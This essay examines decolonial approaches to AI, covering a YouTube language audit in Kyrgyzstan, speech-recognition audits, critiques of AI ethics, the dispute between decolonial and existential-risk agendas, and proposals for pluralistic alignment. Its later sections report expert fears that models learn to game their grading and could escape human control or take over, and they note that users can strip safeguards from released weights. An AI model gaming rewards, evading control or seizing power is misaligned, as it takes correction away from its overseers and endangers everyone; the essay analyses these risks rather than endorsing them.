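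Analysts may find these three categories hard to apply consistently, because the same case can reasonably fit two of them. In 2020 Mohamed and colleagues listed filters that flag queer slang as toxic under algorithmic oppression, but in Boston Review they used the same kind of filter to illustrate algorithmic dispossession.

### Three applied studies

In *African Data Ethics*, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) thematically analysed 50 documents and developed what they call a framework for "Black Decolonial Data Science", with six major and 19 minor principles. This is close to reverse tutelage through reading, since a data team that adopts the framework starts from African thought instead of adding it to a Western list. Analysing documents can show what their writers recommend, but not whether a team that follows the advice will build a different system.

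*Empire Amplifier* provides much stronger evidence about a working system. Nel Escher and colleagues started from Kyrgyz parents' fear that YouTube was encouraging their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In earlier fieldwork, the researchers had spent about eight months with 15 families in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's capital. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. Parents had tried to change this without success. When one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children began watching almost everything in English.

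For the new study, the researchers wrote programs that imitated users and recorded what YouTube recommended. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Searches on children's topics returned more Russian and less Kyrgyz than searches on adult topics, even when the researchers used equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms. For terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds that a result was in Russian were nearly five times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz.

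In another experiment, a simulated child watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browsed for eight steps. At the first step, YouTube recommended more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. By the last step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones in the recommendations. A simulated adult who had watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting mainly Kyrgyz recommendations.

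A shortage of Kyrgyz videos is probably not the whole explanation, because just two channels offer more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's content. Escher and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, but they name popularity as one possibility. Russian influence alone also does not easily explain the drift towards English and wordless videos.

The researchers tried to repeat the audit in Algeria, where they expected YouTube to favour French, the colonial language. Instead, it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. Escher and colleagues concluded that researchers should find out what worries a community before they decide what to measure. This is a good argument for reverse tutelage. The Algerian result also counts against using colonial history alone to predict what a system will do, since that history led the researchers to expect the wrong language.

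The study also found that if a simulated adult watched Kyrgyz videos on a device before a child who also watched Kyrgyz videos, Kyrgyz recommendations stayed ahead of Russian and English ones at all eight steps. Parents can therefore improve their children's recommendations by watching Kyrgyz videos on a phone before their children use it. This works around YouTube's algorithm but gives parents no say in how the company designs it.

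The families had more influence over the research. Its questions developed through conversations among the families, the research assistants, and the American and Kyrgyz authors. The students did ordinary data work, labelling for about $10.80 an hour. Escher and colleagues draw on other writing about decolonial computing and do not cite the 2020 proposal. Their results therefore support the general approach but do not show that Mohamed, Png and Isaac influenced it.

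Cunningham and colleagues cite the proposal in their theory and in their argument that communities should help decide whether to deploy a speech-recognition system. They object to the field's reliance on word error rate, which measures how many words a system gets wrong but treats all mistakes equally. Yoruba, for example, uses high, middle and low tones to distinguish words, so a transcript can be nearly right and still have the wrong meaning.

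Their alternative is an audit that looks for three harms:

- Misrecognition is a failure to produce an accurate transcript or to identify what the speaker wants.
- Misalignment is a plausible result that loses the speaker's meaning, as when a system ignores the difference between the Hindi words "aap" and "tum", which mark respect and social distance.
- Mistrust is the loss of confidence that leads people to stop using a system.

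Auditors would first define the setting and its risks, then build a test set that includes idioms and switches between languages. Fluent speakers from the community would help evaluate the results and would settle disagreements themselves, rather than leave them to an outside majority. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that a community may reasonably want a system not to recognise its speech, for example to avoid surveillance. Respecting that wish would give people the power of refusal that solidarity seems to require.

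But Cunningham and colleagues only propose the framework and report no experiment. They leave later studies to test whether their audits would lead designers to different priorities than word error rates do.

### Too impractical or too mild

In March 2024 the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, met to talk about the proposal by Mohamed and colleagues. The six people listed as attending included data scientists, university lecturers and an Australian public servant. They found some of the language "quite thick" and wondered how feasible it was to do the tactics justice. They said that academics who spend too long doing things right publish less than their less scrupulous rivals. They also said that companies driven by growth give staff few resources for criticism outside their main role, and that a product manager may be responsible for a single button. Even so, the group judged the tactics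 effective "to an extent" and wanted to try them.

Six people can't represent the whole profession, and clearer writing could fix the language. The problem of incentives is more serious. In Boston Review, the authors note that several large AI conferences now require researchers to include statements on the potential impacts of their work. But a compulsory statement can easily become the kind of secondary task that critical technical practice was supposed to replace. The authors accept that raising awareness is not enough, and call for outside audits, better standards for data collection and stronger links between AI ethics and human rights law. The club's members also thought some top-down regulation was necessary, so they and the authors largely agree that a team can't sustain the tactics by goodwill alone.

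Other critics think such reforms don't go far enough. Rachel Adams, in a 2021 essay on whether AI can be decolonised, treats AI ethics itself as a colonial rationality. Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022), a session on ethics and the rule of law, explored a similar connection between AI ethics and the Western ethics that served to justify colonial rule. If these critics are right, a team that adds a decolonial question to its ethics review is still using the framework that caused the problem. The disenclosure Mollema calls for goes further, because no research team could abolish the borders around AI by changing its own habits.

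Mohamed and colleagues share some of this suspicion. They write that supposedly universal ethics often generalises from dominant frameworks, and they also want to dismantle harmful inequalities of power. In their defence, a research team has to start with what it can do. Ethical rules also protect people, including from the colonial-style experiments these critics condemn. Anyone who wants to discard the existing framework needs to explain what would protect research subjects in the meantime.

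In 2022, Png moved closer to the critics' position. She uses "paradox of participation" to describe situations where people are included but structural harms persist. She sees inclusion as only a first step, whose purpose is to redistribute resources, control over the agenda and decision-making power. She proposes three roles for governments, companies, academics and civil society in the Global South: challenging governance arrangements that exclude them, providing expertise on how AI causes harm in their own settings, and developing alternative forms of governance, such as cooperation among Southern countries.

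This form of participation goes further than asking affected users for feedback, but it doesn't specify who in the Global South should receive the power. African authorities can adopt their own AI policies and still rely on outside ideas. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) argues that Africa's national and regional frameworks borrow outside models with limited adaptation to local knowledge and legal traditions.

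Governments and citizens may also want different things, as Png acknowledges. When Kenya's government introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. Giving Kenya's government more power over AI would not necessarily have helped the Kenyans who challenged the system.

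## Disputes over politics and existential risk

Png told Engadget in July 2020 that the authors were arguing for "a proper ceding of power", and that decolonising AI would mean dismantling technology that deepens inequality. These aims are openly political, so a sceptic may ask whether they belong in technical research.

### The charge of politicisation

No critic seems to have published this charge against the 2020 paper specifically. The charge follows from the value-free ideal of science, whose defenders want scientists to weigh evidence without relying on contextual values.

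The charge that politics biases research is a serious one for decolonial AI. Mohamed and colleagues want researchers to place unfair algorithms in the context of racial capitalism, class inequality and "heteronormative patriarchy, rooted in colonial history". Scholars disagree about whether these terms describe the world correctly, so a team that builds them into its method has taken a side before collecting any data. Mohamed and colleagues also count activism as part of critical technical practice, alongside research, testing, organising and policy. A researcher who both campaigns against a system and audits it has a reason to hope that the audit finds harm.

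Colleagues who disagree may be shut out. Mohamed and colleagues write that discussions of power in AI "are incomplete if they fail to recognise colonial continuities". By that standard, an engineer's work is incomplete if she thinks weak regulation explains a harm better than colonial history does, however good her statistics are. Png was blunter with Engadget, saying that the systems she wanted people to identify "are systems of white supremacy, they are systems of racial capitalism". An applicant who rejects that description could reasonably doubt that a team committed to it would hire him.

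The usual reply is that there is no neutral alternative. Choosing a problem already involves contextual values. A laboratory that works on targeting advertisements instead of detecting crop disease has ranked one above the other, even if nobody there discusses politics. An essay in Times Higher Education makes a similar point about the finished product: machines inherit meaning from their context, and "that inheritance is never neutral". Png also said that researchers could now talk about race without risking their careers or their authority as technologists. If she was right that doing so had been risky, the supposedly neutral culture had also been excluding people.

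This reply works against anyone who thinks AI research was free of values before decolonial theorists arrived, but it doesn't show that the theorists brought the right values. A libertarian or a Catholic ethicist could use the same premise to bring a quite different theory into AI research. The reply also doesn't address the main worry of defenders of the value-free ideal, which is that values will influence how researchers assess evidence. They already concede that values influence which problems researchers choose.

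A better defence is to use the theory to choose questions and then answer them with data. Escher's team did this when they audited YouTube in Algeria. Colonial history led them to expect a bias towards French, but they still found that they were wrong. Someone who rejects the whole theory could repeat the audit. This defence doesn't cover the claim that work without colonial history is incomplete, since no audit could provide evidence against that claim. A team could drop the claim and keep the questions, though critics who already find the tactics too mild would be unlikely to welcome this.

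### Safety in the 2020 paper

Mohamed and colleagues call the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, a critical issue. They don't oppose research on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They criticise the drafters of the 2017 Asilomar principles for concentrating on AGI and autonomous weapons without recognising that threats to peace and security affect conflict zones in developing countries first. They also criticise the drafters for not distinguishing "social safety" from technical safety. The paper doesn't define social safety, but the term seems to mean protection from harms that depend on who holds power, including harms from a system that works as designed.

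Mohamed, Png and Isaac discuss alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend. In the specification problem, they call the intended behaviour the ideal specification and the actual behaviour the revealed specification, and they ask who gets to write the ideal specification.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why that question matters as well as the engineering. Zhang and Lu (2026) write in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that the authorities' risk-scoring disproportionately targeted immigrant families, including many with dual citizenship linked to former Dutch colonies. If officials wanted only to catch fraud, the system departed from its ideal specification, and better engineering might have helped. But if they wanted to treat foreign families as suspects, the system did what they wanted, and aligning it more closely with their wishes would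 have made the harm worse.

The same holds for much more capable systems. Technical alignment fails if nobody can control an AI, but even if it succeeds, an AI that obeys one company or government could leave billions of people without a say in their own future.

### The case for conflict

The two kinds of safety are compatible in principle, but they compete for money and attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Critics think the focus on a future catastrophe takes resources from people AI is already harming.

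In 2021, Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argued that people in the Global South already face risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those from superintelligent AI. They gave three kinds of example:

- Military: a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used autonomous weapons against retreating fighters and supply convoys.
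- Economic: automation threatens work that rich countries send abroad, such as call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and poorer states may lack the welfare systems to support those who lose it.
- Environmental: mining for AI hardware and the dumping of electronic waste fall heavily on countries with weak protections.

They argue more broadly that a threat's danger depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the threat itself. A shock that a rich country could absorb may destroy a poor community. This is a sensible correction, because researchers in the field tend to picture single, sudden disasters.

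The claim of equal magnitude is much harder to defend. Some of the military evidence concerns drones under human control. People who lose their jobs can still find other work or demand compensation, whereas extinction is irreversible. Singh and Vale respond with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They think this should include a future in which humanity survives but with ecological collapse and widespread misery. It would if the misery were permanent, but their examples don't show that it would be.

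Other critics examine longtermism, the philosophy behind the funding, which holds that benefiting people in the far future is a moral priority. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that it justifies moving resources away from vulnerable people alive today, including those in the Global South. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Beckstead later ran a longtermist fund. Png had named the belief that some lives are worth more than others as a core principle of coloniality. Beckstead's reasoning was about economic effects, not race, but the resulting ranking of lives is much like the colonial one.

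The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, states their thesis that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability.

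The link to eugenics doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a belief with objectionable origins can still be true. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on this history. In Jaiswal's summary (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, 2025), engineers can't design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, because nobody has said what it should and shouldn't be used for. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose. Many people who fear that AI will cause human extinction also think that developers are building systems they can't adequately test.

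### Extinction and unaccountable power

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, the writer Ozy Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Brennan says that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Brennan also argues that most things that are good for people now, such as food, education and protection from malaria, also help humanity in the long run. This doesn't adequately answer Beckstead, whose ranking of lives depends on how much weight he gives to distant effects. But people can worry about extinction without accepting that ranking.

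With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future people. Most of those lives would be in poorer countries, where most people live. A decolonial researcher who cares about the Global South therefore has a strong reason to care about extinction risk if it isn't negligible.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is far from negligible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he warned of a high risk of a takeover within three years at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the coming year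 alone. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Still, if the 10% figure is ten times too high, the risk for the coming year is about 1%.

Such a short deadline is awkward for decolonial AI because reverse tutelage and affective communities depend on trust that can take years to build. A government that expects a takeover by 2029 may decide it has no time for citizens' juries. But colonised people have good reason to distrust anyone who says a matter is too urgent to wait for their consent.

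Christiano's description of an AI takeover also brings the two agendas closer. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would "call the shots" and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the 2020 paper's terms, all of humanity would then be at the periphery. Both groups fear a power that people can neither refuse nor remove, although decolonial critics mostly fear the owners of AI systems, while people concerned with existential risk fear the systems themselves.

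The two sides also sometimes want the same policy. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause. Torres and Gebru place Yudkowsky among the TESCREALists. Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said of the AI laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

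The conflict returns when someone has to enforce such a policy. Extinction would harm everyone, but the measures against it could leave a few companies or governments in charge of AI. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that people should take a recent warning from the AI company Anthropic seriously, but not let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with China.

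### Is extinction a Northern worry?

Singh and Vale complain that the debate over existential risk is centred on the North. Its best-known institutions and funders are mostly American and British, but the worry has spread. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

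In the essay's next paragraph, on inequality, the author cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and says developing countries have little voice in setting the rules. Later the author calls for computing power and training for the Global South, to avoid "a new historical injustice" in AI. So at least one influential writer outside the West sees no need to choose between the two concerns.

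But China is an odd representative of the periphery, since it is one of the two leading AI powers. The essay also serves Chinese interests, for example by condemning export controls. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

Public opinion on AI is mixed. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, in which 52% of people in both Brazil and the United States were concerned about AI in daily life. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones in Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but also in Israel and South Korea, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the results. In every country,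 more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it.

Gallup, which also polled 37 countries, found more optimism than concern about AI overall, but high levels of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). It called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

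These results only loosely fit the idea that existential risk is a Northern worry, and they concern AI in general. A Nigerian can be excited about AI at work and still fear that it will end in disaster. Almost three in four Americans fear that AI could threaten human survival, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Pollsters would have to ask Ghanaians and Brazilians the same question to find out how far this fear is Northern. Even then, the results would not show whether the fear is justified.

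### Attempts to join the two

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, proposes letting many people write their own ideal specifications for large language models. He argues that a company behaves as a metropole when it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and trains them into a model that people everywhere use. He calls this moral absolutism and compares it with how colonial rulers suppressed the moral traditions of the people they governed.

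His remedy is three kinds of openness. The first is openness of models, so that others can download and change them. For example, Jacaranda Health, an organisation working on maternal health in East Africa, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili. The second is openness to society, which lets affected communities take part. The third is openness to excluded knowledges, including moral ideas that people express through music, drama or ceremony instead of written rules.

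Local versions of a model are fairly cheap to make. Low-rank adaptation, one of the methods Varshney describes, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A developer can train two smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to get a correction the size of the full layer. The two grids contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the layer itself. A clinic and a school could each add its own correction to the same base model.

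For the moral side, Varshney draws on Hinduism, which has a long tradition of argument and no single founder or book. Some Indian schools of thought reject its oldest scriptures, the Vedas. He borrows *viśeṣa-dharma*, right and wrong as they apply in a particular context. A model might then answer a question about end-of-life care differently in two hospitals that serve different communities. He ends with a reference architecture, a general plan for how the software components could fit together.

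The proposal conflicts with some work on existential risk over openness. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, users can remove its safeguards as easily as they can add local values, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. Chinese developers defend such releases partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt the models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the Qiushi essay describes criminals using open-source tools to mass-produce false content. A compromise would be to keep a few limits everywhere, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons, and leave the rest to communities, though somebody would still have to write the shared limits.

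A different objection comes from research on caste, the hereditary ranking of people in South Asia. In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini image generator 16 Indian names, some associated with upper or lower castes and others ambiguous or without a surname. They had it draw these people alone and in pairs, in activities such as eating, studying, working and worshipping, which produced 1,536 images. They concluded that caste surnames were not the only source of bias, and that the model imposed a moral order of caste on everyday scenes. They relied on their own interpretation of the images and tested only one model, so it's hard to say how large or common the bias is.

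Their historical argument matters more for Varshney's proposal. British surveys turned caste into fixed administrative categories, but Singh and colleagues stress that colonialism did not invent caste, which they trace to ancient Hindu texts. Removing colonial influence would therefore leave the older hierarchy in place. Appealing to Hindu tradition in the name of decolonisation could even restore the authority of Brahmins, the caste at the top. Context-specific duty is especially risky to borrow, because classical Hindu law assigned many duties by caste. Varshney can answer that his approach welcomes dissenters, but lower-caste people have often had no part in the argument. Singh and colleagues want developers to combine decolonial and anti-caste approaches.

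Zhang and Lu's proposal for "relational pluriversal alignment" partly answers this objection. "Pluriversal" describes a world with room for many ways of knowing. They criticise earlier pluriversal work for treating groups such as "Global South users" as having one fixed set of preferences, when a well-paid programmer and a content moderator in insecure work in the same country may have little in common. They argue that the people most exposed to a system's harms should have more say over it, and that developers should consider someone's position, such as their working conditions or dependence on a platform, before their cultural identity. They also argue that alignment should build on solidarity between people who share a risk, wherever they live, instead of averaging everyone's preferences.

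Under these commitments, a Dalit (a member of one of the castes once called "untouchable") would not have to accept a Brahmin as the voice of Indian values. The commitments also cover existential risk, though Zhang and Lu don't discuss it. If an AI could kill everyone, everyone is exposed and has a claim to a say in whether a company builds it. But people who share a risk can disagree about it. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure may want faster progress, while her neighbour wants AI development to stop. Zhang and Lu offer no procedure for deciding between them, and describe their framework as more a critical lens than a design blueprint.
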